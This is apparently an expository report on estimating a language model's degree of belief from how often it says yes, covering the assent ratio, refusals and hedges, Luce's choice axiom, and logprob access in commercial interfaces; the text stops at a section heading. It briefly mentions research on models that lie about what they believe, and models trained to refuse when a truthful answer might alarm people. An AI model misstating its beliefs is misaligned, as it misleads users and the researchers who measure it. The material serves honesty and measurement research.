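# Inferring a language model's credence from how often it assents, when it may refuse or go off topic

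## Credence, assent and the probabilities of replies

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Philosophers and statisticians developed the notion for people, who are often unsure whether a claim is true. Researchers now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A simple way to estimate a model's credence in a proposition is to ask the model whether it is true and find the probability that the model says yes. But models also refuse, warn about their own limits, hedge, or go off topic. These replies take up probability that might otherwise have gone to a yes or a no, so the estimate depends on how the researcher treats them.

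Credences differ from beliefs about chances, though both involve numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and it lands under a cup. The chance of heads is now 0 or 1 because the coin has already landed, but a person who has not looked should still have a credence of about 0.5 in heads. A meteorologist may be almost certain (credence 0.99) that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.3. If a model replies "There is a 30 per cent chance of rain", the 30 per cent is part of the reply's content. It is different from the probability that the model would give that reply, and both are different from the model's credence in rain, if it has one.

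### From tokens to replies

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe a language model as a function. It takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities sum to 1. To produce text, a program picks one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the input and runs the model again.

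The probability of a whole reply follows by multiplication. If a reply to the question q consists of the tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, then

P(reply | q) = P(t₁ | q) × P(t₂ | q, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given" and the last token is a special one that ends the reply. Take the question "Is Lima the capital of Peru?" and suppose that the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.70 as the first token, a full stop 0.60 after that, and the end of the reply 0.90 after the full stop. The reply "Yes." then has a reply probability of 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.378. The other 0.322 of the probability on "Yes" goes to longer replies that begin with the same word. Most of these will affirm that Lima is the capital, but "Yes, people often ask me that" would not. Counting the ending token matters for the bookkeeping too: it makes complete replies exclude one another, so that their probabilities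 can be added without counting anything twice.

Any single long reply has a very low probability. In an example from Keeling and Street, a reply of fifty words, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about 0.000014. We therefore learn about the model's answer from the total probability of a class of replies, such as all the ways of saying yes.

These numbers are probabilities that a token will follow a given text, whereas a credence is a degree of confidence that a proposition is true. The two can be very different. A model that continues a ghost story may give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 after a child in the story asks whether the house is haunted, but that number reflects how such stories usually go. Inferring a credence from output probabilities requires what Keeling and Street call a bridge principle, a rule that states which credence a given set of those probabilities is evidence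 for. Asking the model directly, "Is it the case that p?", is an attempt to connect the two, because "yes", though only a token or two, expresses agreement with p when it answers that question.

### What a model can reply

Let p be the proposition that a glass of wine a day shortens life. The replies to "Is it the case that p?" fall into six kinds.

| Kind of reply | Example | Where its probability goes |
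|---|---|---|
| Assent | "Yes, it does." | a |
| Dissent | "No, it doesn't." | d |
| Hedge | "Probably." | needs a rule of its own |
| Refusal | "I'd rather not say whether it does." | non-answer |
| Bare disclaimer | "I'm an AI system, not a doctor." | non-answer |
| Off-topic text | "Red wine goes well with lamb." | non-answer |

The assent probability, a, is the total probability of the replies that affirm p, and the dissent probability, d, is the total probability of those that deny it. Hedges, and replies such as "I doubt it", express an attitude somewhere in between, so they also bear on the credence. Once the researcher has decided how to assign the hedges, the remaining probability, 1 − a − d, belongs to the non-answers, which neither affirm nor deny p.

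In a refusal, the model declines to say whether p is true. A disclaimer is a statement about the model's role or limits, and an answer can follow it. For example, "I'm not a doctor, but yes, it does" is an assent with a disclaimer attached. A disclaimer is a non-answer only if no answer follows it. Off-topic replies matter too, because a model gives at least a little probability to almost any continuation. Keeling and Street mention "triangle" and "Basingstoke" as possible replies to a question about who directed a film.

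Now suppose that a researcher has put the question about wine to a model, assigned the hedges, and found these totals:

- a = 0.32
- d = 0.18
- non-answers = 0.50

The numbers are invented, and this report uses the same case throughout to compare methods. One could take the model's credence in p to be 0.32, the probability that it assents. That would make the model look doubtful about p, although it says yes nearly twice as often as it says no. One could instead set the non-answers aside and take the share of assent among the remaining replies, 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.18) = 0.64, called the assent ratio. The model would then appear to lean towards p. Or the credence may be some other number, if the model is more likely to refuse when it would otherwise have said yes than when it would have said no. We cannot tell which answer is right from the three totals alone.

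### Who wants the number

Much of the demand for estimates of a model's credence comes from research on honesty. *Tall tales at different scales*, a study of truthfulness in language models, defines lying as a contradiction between what a model says and what it believes. Applying this definition requires some estimate of the belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, point out that the MASK benchmark, a test of whether models lie, rests on the same premise. Assent probabilities are an awkward tool for this purpose, because if a model lies about p whenever someone asks, a credence computed from its answers will match the lie.

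Some researchers want a model's confidence scores to be honest as well as useful. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the claims to which it gives 80 per cent confidence are true. Calibration is useful in a medical assistant, say, but a model could acquire it by imitating a calibrated person. Developers who want a model to be honest about its uncertainty also need to know whether the confidence it reports matches its credence. Keeling and Street find this distinction in the engineers' stated aims.

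A second use is in tests of coherence, which check whether a set of credences obeys the axioms of probability. Credences in p and in not-p, for example, should sum to 1. Philosophers illustrate what goes wrong when they don't with a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses whatever happens. Someone with credence 0.7 in p and 0.5 in not-p, who buys bets at the prices these imply, will pay £0.70 for a ticket worth £1 if p is true and £0.50 for a ticket worth £1 if p is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the buyer loses £0.20. Coherence has some practical importance because people now use models to express beliefs, rank alternatives and recommend actions, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites recent work in which the rationality of such outputs varies substantially between models. Freedman and Toni's 2025 work, cited in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), suggests that models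 cannot report their credences in a way that satisfies the basic axioms. That result covers credences stated in words and leaves open whether credences computed from assent probabilities are more coherent.

Surveys of model opinion are a third use. Keeling and Street cite one on moral beliefs, Scherrer and colleagues' *Evaluating the moral beliefs encoded in LLMs*. A survey that records only a model's most likely answer treats a lean of 51 per cent and a conviction of 99 per cent as the same opinion. Commercial chatbots probably decline contested moral questions more often than any others, so how such a survey treats refusals could well determine its results.

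### Whether models have credences at all

All of this assumes that the model has a credence to estimate. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. If these attributions were shorthand for token probabilities, they would cover only claims about which token comes next, but researchers also attribute credences in claims about films, medicine and logic. On the literal reading, if models have no credences, every such attribution is false, however careful the measurement.

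Keeling and Street find the evidence that language models have credences inconclusive. They set aside a model's own reports, because training on human text would lead a model to talk about its confidence whether or not it had any. A better argument is that some models can move through a simulated space by text commands and then describe its layout. Internal degrees of confidence about the space would explain this ability, but statistical patterns in language that happen to suffice for the task might also explain it. The most direct evidence comes from probes, small networks trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a sentence it is processing is true. Probes do better than chance, which suggests that the activity carries information about truth. Keeling and Street reply that such information need not amount to belief, because desires that happened to correlate with truth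 would also let a probe succeed. A probe's success also doesn't establish that the model pairs each proposition with a degree of confidence, as a credence requires.

There is a philosophical argument that some language models have beliefs and others don't. Beliefs are meant to be true, so a false belief has failed in a way that a false supposition or daydream has not. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, much of which is false. An internal state that helps the model predict a false sentence has done what training shaped it to do. Truth is therefore not its standard, and models that have only been pre-trained do not generally have beliefs. Fine-tuning, a later and more targeted stage, can change this. When developers tune a model for truthfulness, for instance by rewarding replies that human raters judge to be accurate,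 its internal states acquire the function of getting things right, and they may then count as beliefs. Training from the start on text that someone has selected for its truth could have the same effect. Training on text that merely happens to be mostly true would not, because the argument depends on what the training is meant to achieve.

Proponents of the argument concede one weakness, which is that raters reward what they believe to be true, and their beliefs may be false. The argument also assumes that the internal states represent the world, while much of Keeling and Street's doubt concerns what those states are. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns which models could have beliefs if their internal states are of the right sort, and Keeling and Street argue that nobody has yet established what sort they are.

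Other philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that role-play describes a chatbot's behaviour better than mental states do. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson argue that suitably trained models do hold coherent degrees of belief and can revise them rationally. Their evidence comes from experiments with models that they pre-trained on carefully designed synthetic text. Those models are very different from a commercial chatbot. *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025) rejects several arguments that models cannot have beliefs and treats the question as an empirical one. Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for an internal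 representation of belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model in what it does. They consider coherence too weak on its own, because many structures inside a model will satisfy it approximately.

The strongest recent evidence is behavioural. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They prompted the models in 16 ways on each case, sometimes asking how likely something was and sometimes asking for a decision or offering a bet. They then tried to account for all 16 answers with a single hidden number per case, requiring that a higher number always make the corresponding choice more likely. Without such restrictions, one number can encode any behaviour. For highly capable models, the number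 inferred from one group of answers ranked the held-out answers correctly in about 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50. The rankings were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement.

That is good evidence that something like a degree of belief organises what capable models do. It most directly supports credences in the behaviourist sense common in economics, where a credence is whatever number best makes sense of an agent's choices. Keeling and Street, however, hold that researchers mean a real internal state that causes the behaviour. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. Their data are also of little use for studying non-answers, because they kept a case only if they could parse all 16 replies. For one model, Llama 3.1 70B,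 that left 63 per cent of the werewolf cases.

Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each stretch of reasoning. In most settings, about half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which stretch of reasoning preceded them. An estimate such as 0.64 therefore describes a model's credence given the text in front of it, and the same model may have a different credence in p after a page of reasoning about wine.

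## From the probability of "yes" to the assent ratio

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, proposed the assent ratio as a measure of how strongly a model believes something. They wanted to know whether the rules of probability apply to a model's credences, so they first had to derive credences in propositions from token probabilities. They call their approach the Minimal Assent Connection. A model minimally assents to p if it gives "yes" a sufficiently high probability as the next token after the question "Is it the case that p?" The approach works for any proposition that fits into the question and uses only probabilities the model already computes.

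Hofweber and colleagues reach their formula in three steps. Keeling and Street consider the same three formulas, which they call simple, additive and normalised, as possible bridge principles and reject all three.

### Three formulas

The simple principle equates the model's credence in p, or cr(p) for short, with the probability of a single word:

cr(p) = P("yes" | Is it the case that p?)

A model that is more confident in p should, other things being equal, be more likely to say yes, so we might take its probability of answering "Yes" as its credence in p. If the model in the wine example gives "Yes" a probability of 0.25 as its first token, its credence that a glass of wine a day shortens life would be 0.25. But the model can also agree by replying "Indeed" or "It does", and the probability of "Yes" doesn't include the probability of those replies.

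*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the probability of one word can mislead. After "A computer is not an", the small model SmolLM2-135M gives "airplane" a probability of 0.0055, even though the sentence would be plainly true, because it spreads its probability over dozens of other words that would fit. After "A computer is an", the probability of "airplane" is about 170 times lower. Comparing the two probabilities is informative, but neither is anything like a degree of belief.

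The additive principle therefore counts every way of agreeing:

cr(p) = a = the sum of P(s | Is it the case that p?) over all assenting replies s

The sum includes replies of several words, such as "I couldn't agree more", and in principle it has infinitely many terms. If the wine model's other assents have a total probability of 0.07, the estimate rises from 0.25 to 0.32. Hofweber and colleagues could instead have made the model choose between "yes" and "no", but they decided against this because it would change either the model or the text it responds to.

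They argue that 0.32 is still too low, because the model may also reply that, as an AI language model, it can't discuss such matters. Under the additive principle, a model that declined to answer 99 times in 100 could not have a credence above 0.01 in anything. Non-answers would also make a model look incoherent. Suppose the wine model assents to not-p with probability 0.18, as often as it dissents from p. Its credences in p and not-p would then sum to 0.50 instead of 1, because half its replies are non-answers.

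The last step is to divide by the total probability of assent and dissent:

cr(p) = a / (a + d)

This is the assent ratio, 0.64 for the wine model.

Using the assent ratio doesn't make a model coherent by definition. The model's credence in not-p has to be measured with a separate question, "Is it the case that a glass of wine a day does not shorten life?", not taken from the 0.36 share of dissent from p. If the model assents to that question with probability 0.25 and dissents with probability 0.25, its credence in not-p is 0.50. Its credences in p and not-p, 0.64 and 0.50, then sum to 1.14. Hofweber and colleagues accept this result. They think a rational believer should assent to not-p as strongly as it dissents from p, but they treat a model that fails to do so as irrational, not as lacking credences.

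All three formulas rely on the idea that confidence makes "yes" more likely. This is a reason to expect a higher ratio for propositions the model believes more strongly, but much less reason to expect a credence of 0.8 to produce a ratio of 0.8. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that Lima is the capital of Peru may well say yes every time they are asked, and a model that has learned to give its best guess could do the same. Its ratio would then be close to 1 even if it never refused.

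### Why Keeling and Street reject the formula

Keeling and Street raise two objections to the normalised principle. First, it ignores replies such as "probably" and "unlikely", which express an attitude to p just as "yes" does. Second, it gives different results when the researcher rewords the question, with no good reason to prefer one wording to another. Hofweber and colleagues leave out hedges on purpose, so that they can ask whether a model that claims to be certain really has a high credence. Asking this would be pointless if the claim had helped determine the credence.

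The two papers also differ on what the formula is supposed to do. Keeling and Street judge a bridge principle by the evidence it provides about an internal state of the model. Hofweber and colleagues present theirs as an account of what a model's credence is, at least for what they call revealed belief, which shows in answers to questions. If the ratio is the credence, then the choice of wording and the treatment of hedges are parts of a definition, and there is no separate credence that the formula could measure incorrectly.

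But their own argument depends on such a fact, because they reject the first two formulas for setting the credence too low, and a number can be too low only compared with something else. So it seems better to treat the ratio as an estimate, as Keeling and Street do, and ask when it is accurate.

### The Yes-No approximation

Since no one can list every way of agreeing, Hofweber and colleagues suggest a shortcut, the Yes-No approximation. It divides the probability that the next token is "yes" by the total probability that it is "yes" or "no". If the wine model gives "No" a probability of 0.15, the result is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.15) = 0.625, close to the full ratio of 0.64.

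The approximation won't always be so close to the full ratio. Suppose the model gives "No" a probability of only 0.08 and expresses the rest of its dissent in replies such as "There is no good evidence for that." The approximation rises to 0.76, while the full ratio stays at 0.64. The approximation also leaves out answers that follow a disclaimer, because a reply such as "I'm not a doctor, but yes" begins with "I". Hofweber and colleagues regard the size of the discrepancy as an empirical question to settle separately for each model.

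Comparisons of this kind are common. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of model behaviour, pools several spellings of "yes" and of "no" before calculating the ratio. It also computes the total probability of the two groups, which the ratio doesn't show. For example, probabilities of 0.0025 and 0.0015 give a ratio of 0.625, and so do 0.25 and 0.15. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026), several versions of a model judge whether two answers to a question mean the same. Each version counts them as equivalent if "yes" is at least as probable as "no" at the first token. An estimate of credence would also have to take into account how much more probable one word is than the other.

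The approximation has a simple form in terms of the scores inside the model. Before it produces probabilities, a model gives each token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If token k has logit xₖ,

P(k) = exp(xₖ) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(x) over the whole vocabulary. "Yes" and "no" have the same Z, so it cancels:

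P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) = exp(x_yes) / (exp(x_yes) + exp(x_no)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x_yes − x_no)))

The last expression is the logistic function of the difference between the two logits. In the wine example the difference is 0.51, which gives 0.625. This assumes a temperature of 1, which developers typically use in training. A program divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax, so at a temperature of 0.5 the same model would give 0.74.

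The other tokens' logits affect the probabilities of "yes" and "no" only through Z, so they don't change the approximation. Suppose the wine model's refusals mostly begin with "I", which has a probability of 0.40. Adding 1.79 to its logit multiplies exp(x) by six. The probability of "I" rises to 0.80, that of "Yes" falls to 0.083 and that of "No" falls to 0.05, but the approximation remains 0.625. A program that blocked every token except "Yes" and "No" would also produce "Yes" with probability 0.625.

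A tendency to refuse can still distort the estimate. The calculation changes the logit of "I" and holds the other logits fixed, but in a real model all the logits come from the same internal state. Whatever makes a refusal more likely (the subject, the instructions, a round of fine-tuning) can also change the logits of "yes" and "no". For example, developers might train the wine model to be careful about alarming people, and the training might lower the logit of "Yes" by 1 while raising that of "I". The approximation would fall from 0.625 to 0.38, though the model had learned nothing new about wine. Z would still cancel, because the identity holds for any set of logits, but the identity doesn't determine what the logits would have been if the model had no tendency to refuse.

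Even the cancellation is exact only for single tokens. When a reply begins "I'm not a doctor," the model may then answer or refuse, and the more likely it is to refuse then, the less such replies contribute to a and d. If answers that follow a disclaimer lean towards yes more than direct answers do, a higher probability of refusing after the disclaimer will lower the full ratio.

### Are non-answers unrelated to belief?

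Hofweber and colleagues justify the last step by pointing out that a model may reply in a way "completely unrelated to its belief" in p. This could mean that the words of the reply contain no information about p, which is true of "I'd rather not say whether it does." But the ratio assumes that the model is equally likely to give a non-answer whether it would otherwise have assented or dissented. If it isn't, setting non-answers aside can change the result.

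Suppose the wine model would assent with probability 0.64 and dissent with probability 0.36 if it always answered. If non-answers replace half of each, it assents with probability 0.32 and dissents with probability 0.18, and the assent ratio is still 0.64, which is correct. But a model that would assent with probability 0.80 if it always answered produces the same two probabilities when non-answers replace 60 per cent of its assents and 10 per cent of its dissents. Its assent ratio is also 0.64, which is too low. Refusal is content-dependent when, as here, it is more likely to replace one answer than the other.

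Keeling and Street consider a different reason for ignoring some tokens. "Triangle" expresses no attitude to the proposition, so it is not evidence about the model's credence. This reason also concerns what the reply means. Ignoring "triangle" should hardly change the assent ratio, because it's hard to see why a model would say it in place of "yes" more often than in place of "no". But refusals may replace one answer more often than the other, because developers often train models to refuse in order to prevent particular kinds of answer. For example, if a model has learned not to frighten people about their health and is asked whether a habit is dangerous, it may refuse when it would otherwise have said "yes", but freely say "no" when that is reassuring.

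There is some evidence that non-answers can have causes other than the model's view of the question. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 1,000 logic problems, each with a conclusion to classify as true or false. When "Unknown" was added to the permitted answers, the models chose it 34.5 per cent of the time on average. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had a similar effect, though in one reply the model described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option, the models correctly classified about 66 per cent of the problems on which they had abstained, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

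That seems to favour the ratio, since many of these abstentions came from the format of the question. But the models abstained more on the problems they found hard, since they were right on about 91 per cent of the problems they did answer when "Unknown" was available. This would not by itself bias the ratio, because a model that abstains whenever its credence is near 0.5 may still lose equal shares of its assents and dissents on any given problem. The ratio would be biased if the model abstained more often when it would have said "true" than when it would have said "false", and the accuracy figures do not show whether this happened.

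### Luce's choice axiom

Psychologists and economists have long studied the same assumption in human choices. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that each option has a fixed positive strength v, and that the probability of choosing option i from a set S is

P(i | S) = vᵢ / (the sum of v over all the options in S)

The odds between two options therefore don't depend on what else is available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the wine example, the odds of assent to dissent are 0.32 to 0.18, or 16 to 9. If the model could no longer refuse, the odds would stay at 16 to 9 under Luce's axiom, so it would assent with probability 0.64. Using the assent ratio to estimate how often the model would assent if it always answered means assuming the axiom.

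The axiom fails when one option is a substitute for another. The economist Gerard Debreu made this point in 1960, and *RLHF and IIA* (2023) illustrates it with pets. When people guess someone's favourite pet, half say "dog" and half say "cat". Then "feline" is added as an option. The axiom keeps the odds of "dog" to "cat" at 1 to 1, so if the people who would say "cat" are indifferent between "cat" and "feline", all three answers must have probability 1/3. But a synonym for "cat" gives no one a reason to stop saying "dog", so the sensible prediction is 1/2 for "dog" and 1/4 each for "cat" and "feline".

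A refusal can take probability from "yes", just as "feline" can take it from "cat". If the wine model refuses mostly to avoid giving bad news, then without the option to refuse, most of the probability on refusals would go to "yes". The assent ratio instead divides the 0.50 on non-answers in proportion to the existing answers, giving 0.32 to assent and 0.18 to dissent.

The softmax function has the same form as Luce's formula, with exp(x) as the strength of each token. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that a model must therefore satisfy the axiom within a single prompt. Whether the odds stay the same across prompts that offer different options is an empirical question. Several researchers have tested this by adding or removing options that the prompt lists. None removed refusals from a plain yes-or-no question, which would test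 the ratio more directly, but their results give little reason to assume the axiom holds.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026), which asks models questions from the World Values Survey, describes the effect of removing an unpopular answer. Asked how important family is, a model might give 84 per cent to "very important" and 7 per cent to "not very important" when "not at all important" is also on the list. Without that last option, the figures might become 75 and 15 per cent. In this illustration, the odds of "very important" against "not very important" fall from 12:1 to 5:1, although the removed option had very little probability.

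Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between two investment portfolios, then added a third with a lower expected return and a higher risk than either. Their index equals 1 if the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other stay the same, and 0.5 if they change by a factor of three. The averages ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o at 0.301 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet at 0.503. The order in which models ranked portfolios was much more stable than the strength of their preferences, which is a problem for the assent ratio because it is meant to measure strength. Buchanan and Foster suspect that the odds change partly because models are sensitive to an option's position in the list. If so, a question without a list might do better, although Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.802 despite being one of the models most sensitive to position.

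Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) ran the most careful test, in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, and fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They had Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text, classify customer queries and news stories. On the closer cases, they measured the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of the correct label against its strongest rival, before and after adding a third label. The typical systematic shift in the two main sets of queries was between 0.20 and 0.52, depending on the label added. Random variation between identical requests accounted for only about 0.15 to 0.17. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1 per cent of the probability, changed the odds. A shift of 0.3 would move the wine model's ratio from 0.64 to either 0.57 or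 0.71.

Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label had a larger effect, much as in the pets example. The probability of the correct label fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas Luce's axiom implies a fall to about 0.49. Nearly all of the paraphrase's probability came from the wrong label.

As an exploratory comparison, Rajput and colleagues tested two other systems on the same close cases. Kev-4B scores each option separately before normalising, so the options can't influence one another, and its odds barely moved. The other system was an ordinary language model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base. The researchers listed the options in its prompt and took the probability of each option's name, which is much closer to the Yes-No approximation. The model's log-odds typically shifted by 0.70 to 1.10. A shift of 0.9 would change a ratio of 0.64 to 0.42 or 0.81, depending on its direction.

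Finally, they asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label. Adding labels then barely changed the odds between the original two "yes" probabilities, because each question mentioned only one label. But the label with the highest probability of "yes" was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than the label Jev chose from the full list.

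## Asking the question and estimating the reply probabilities

To calculate an assent ratio, a researcher needs the assent probability, a, and the dissent probability, d. The researcher can read the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens, or ask the question many times, sort the replies and count them. Both methods estimate a and d. If a program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, the share of assenting replies gets closer to a as the number of replies grows.

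### Reading and counting

Reading the probabilities is the more exact method, and for a one-word answer it takes a single request. Commercial interfaces usually return the natural logarithm of a token's probability, or logprob, so a "Yes" with probability 0.25 comes back as −1.39. People who run a model on their own computers can see the probability of every token in its vocabulary, but a commercial interface shows only the generated token and perhaps the 20 most likely alternatives.

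Both a and d are totals over whole replies. As Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length, so no one can add them all up. But a researcher can follow the most likely branches and keep track of how much probability is still unexplored. The wine model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.25 as its first token and "No" 0.15. If we treat every reply that begins with "Yes" as an assent and every reply that begins with "No" as a dissent, 0.60 is still unexplored after one token. The assent ratio could be anything from 0.25, if the rest is all dissent, to 0.85, if it is all assent. The researcher then feeds "I", "It" and the other likely openings back into the model and reads the probabilities of what follows each of them. Once a is at least 0.31, d is at least 0.17 and only 0.05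 is unexplored, the ratio must be between 0.58 and 0.68.

Counting requires only the text of the replies, so it works with any chatbot. The researcher asks the question n times, starting a new conversation each time so that earlier answers can't influence later ones, and divides the number of assents by n to estimate a. Counting also includes answers that follow a disclaimer, which a first-token reading misses. Its disadvantages are that it takes many requests and that the estimate has random error.

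### What commercial interfaces return

With the most capable commercial models, counting replies is often the only option. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, doesn't support logprobs, and users can't turn off its reasoning. The November entry for GPT-6.2 doesn't mention logprobs. Anthropic offers an interface that lets programs written for OpenAI's models use Claude, but its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page lists requests for logprobs among those that have no effect. Most of these ignored requests produce no error message, so a researcher could easily miss the problem. A user in the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level* reported that Google's interface refused to return logprobs for Gemini 2.0 Flash, though that model is now several generations old.

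Some of OpenAI's older models still return logprobs. One user in the thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* got 20 alternatives per token from GPT-4.1 nano. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, other users report that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return the logprob of each token they produce. Requests for several alternatives per token worked on GPT-5.1, caused server errors on GPT-5.2, and failed at first on GPT-5.4 but later succeeded. According to a user in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, these models must run with reasoning turned off, and GPT-5.1 returns no logprobs when its reply must fit a fixed data format. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5.1 in April 2027. Among the newer models, GPT-6.1 Terra may be worth trying because OpenAI lets users turn off its reasoning, which they can't do with GPT-6.1 Sol.

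A researcher can calculate the Yes-No approximation even if the interface returns only the logprob of the token it picked. That logprob gives the token's exact probability, so "Yes" and "No" each need to come up only once. With the wine model, 20 requests would be enough about 96 per cent of the time.

### When the model reasons first

Many recent models write a stretch of reasoning, often hidden from the user, before they reply. The first token then belongs to the reasoning and reveals little about the answer. The probability of the answer "yes" to a question q becomes an average over everything the model might write first:

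P(yes | q) = the sum of P(r | q) × P(yes | q, r) over all possible stretches of reasoning r

Even if the interface returned logprobs for the final reply, a single reading would give P(yes | q, r) for only one stretch of reasoning r, and a model has often settled on an answer by the end of its reasoning. Suppose a model concludes that wine shortens life in 64 per cent of its stretches of reasoning and concludes the opposite in the rest, then gives the matching answer with probability 0.99. Each reading would be either 0.99 or 0.01, although the average would be about 0.64. The researcher therefore has to collect many stretches of reasoning and either average the readings or count the answers.

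It also matters that each reply has its own stretch of reasoning. Sampling ten answers after each of 20 stretches gives 200 answers. If half of the variation in yes-or-no answers depended on the reasoning before them, as Smolin and Wilder found for stated probabilities, those 200 would give an estimate only about as precise as 36 independent answers would.

Interpreting the average is a harder problem. The model in the example is nearly certain each time it finishes reasoning, but not always of the same thing, so 0.64 measures how often its reasoning leads to one conclusion, not its credence after reasoning. Conversely, if reasoning always leaves the model 80 per cent sure of the same answer and it then gives its best guess, the ratio will be 1. To learn the model's credence before it reasons, it seems better to test a version with reasoning switched off, where one exists.

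Some models reason only when the question seems to need it. Anthropic describes thinking on its current Claude models as adaptive, meaning the model determines when and how deeply to think. The Claude 5 models have this on by default. Two hundred replies to one question could therefore include some written after thinking and some written without it. The OpenAI-compatible interface doesn't return the thinking, so the researcher can't use it to tell which replies are which.

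### First tokens and written answers

A first-token reading is useful only if it agrees with what the model goes on to write. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six chat models: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two versions of Mistral 7B Instruct, and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. The researchers used 414 survey questions about public issues, with lettered answers that included "Refused", and asked each question ten times with the answers in a different order. They took the letter with the highest probability at the start of the reply as the first-token choice. They then let the model finish its reply and used a classifier to identify the written choice.

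The letter with the highest first-token probability often differed from the answer the model gave in its text. Among the Llama 2 models, the mismatch fell from 66.2 per cent of questions at 7B to 13.3 per cent at 70B, and the Mistral models generally had lower rates than Llama 2. The 7B Llama model refused up to about half the questions, while the 70B model refused fewer than 10 per cent. Refusals account for only part of the mismatch. Models also tend to open with a word such as "Sure", and if that word is almost certain to be the first token, the letters share the small probability that is left. The most likely letter may then have little to do with the answer the model eventually gives.

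Wang and colleagues tried four instructions. The loosest asked the model to select one of the options. A stricter one told it to give only a single letter, and another told it to start its answer with a letter. The fourth included an example of the format. Compared with the loosest instruction, telling the model to start with a letter reduced the mismatch for every model except the newer Mistral 7B.

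The example made things worse for five of the six models. It ended with "Answer: C", and Llama 2 70B's first-token choice was then C about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when it was told to start with a letter. Its written answers were much more evenly spread. When Wang and colleagues changed the example to "Answer: A/B/C", both the first-token choices and the written answers moved towards A and B. An example that seems to show only the format can therefore change the answer, and a survey of opinions has no correct answer to use as an example.

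The mismatch between first tokens and written answers also appeared on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, at rates of 13.2 to 51.4 per cent for the Llama models and 9.0 to 15.1 per cent for the others. Llama 2 7B scored 41.0 per cent on its written answers but 34.9 per cent on its first tokens. It also refused every question in the section on moral scenarios. In the opinion survey, reordering the options changed the written answers of five of the six models less than it changed their first-token choices.

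These results bear only indirectly on the assent ratio. Wang and colleagues compared the top choices, and in the main experiment the models wrote their replies by taking the most likely token at every step, so neither side of the comparison measures a or d. If the first token favours "no" and the written answer is "yes", the first-token probabilities are clearly a poor guide. They can also be a poor guide when the two agree, because a first-token ratio of 0.55 and a full ratio of 0.95 both favour "yes".

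The six models date from 2023, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. The mismatch was smaller in larger models, which also tend to follow instructions better, so it may well be small in a recent model that answers without reasoning first. A researcher can check by collecting full replies to a sample of the questions and comparing them with the logprobs. This comparison is impossible with GPT-6 Astra, because the model always reasons first and its interface returns no logprobs.

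Reading token probabilities and counting sampled replies can also lead to different conclusions about how confidence changes. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with various kinds of evidence. They measured the models' confidence in their answers using token probabilities, repeated sampling, and a number the model was asked to state. Confidence rose on all three measures when the evidence was good. Misleading evidence significantly widened the gap between confidence and accuracy when confidence was measured by token probabilities or the stated number, but not when it was measured by sampling. The questions weren't yes-or-no, so the study doesn't show how large any difference would be for questions that are, but a finding that appears under only one method deserves some suspicion.

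### Averaging over wordings

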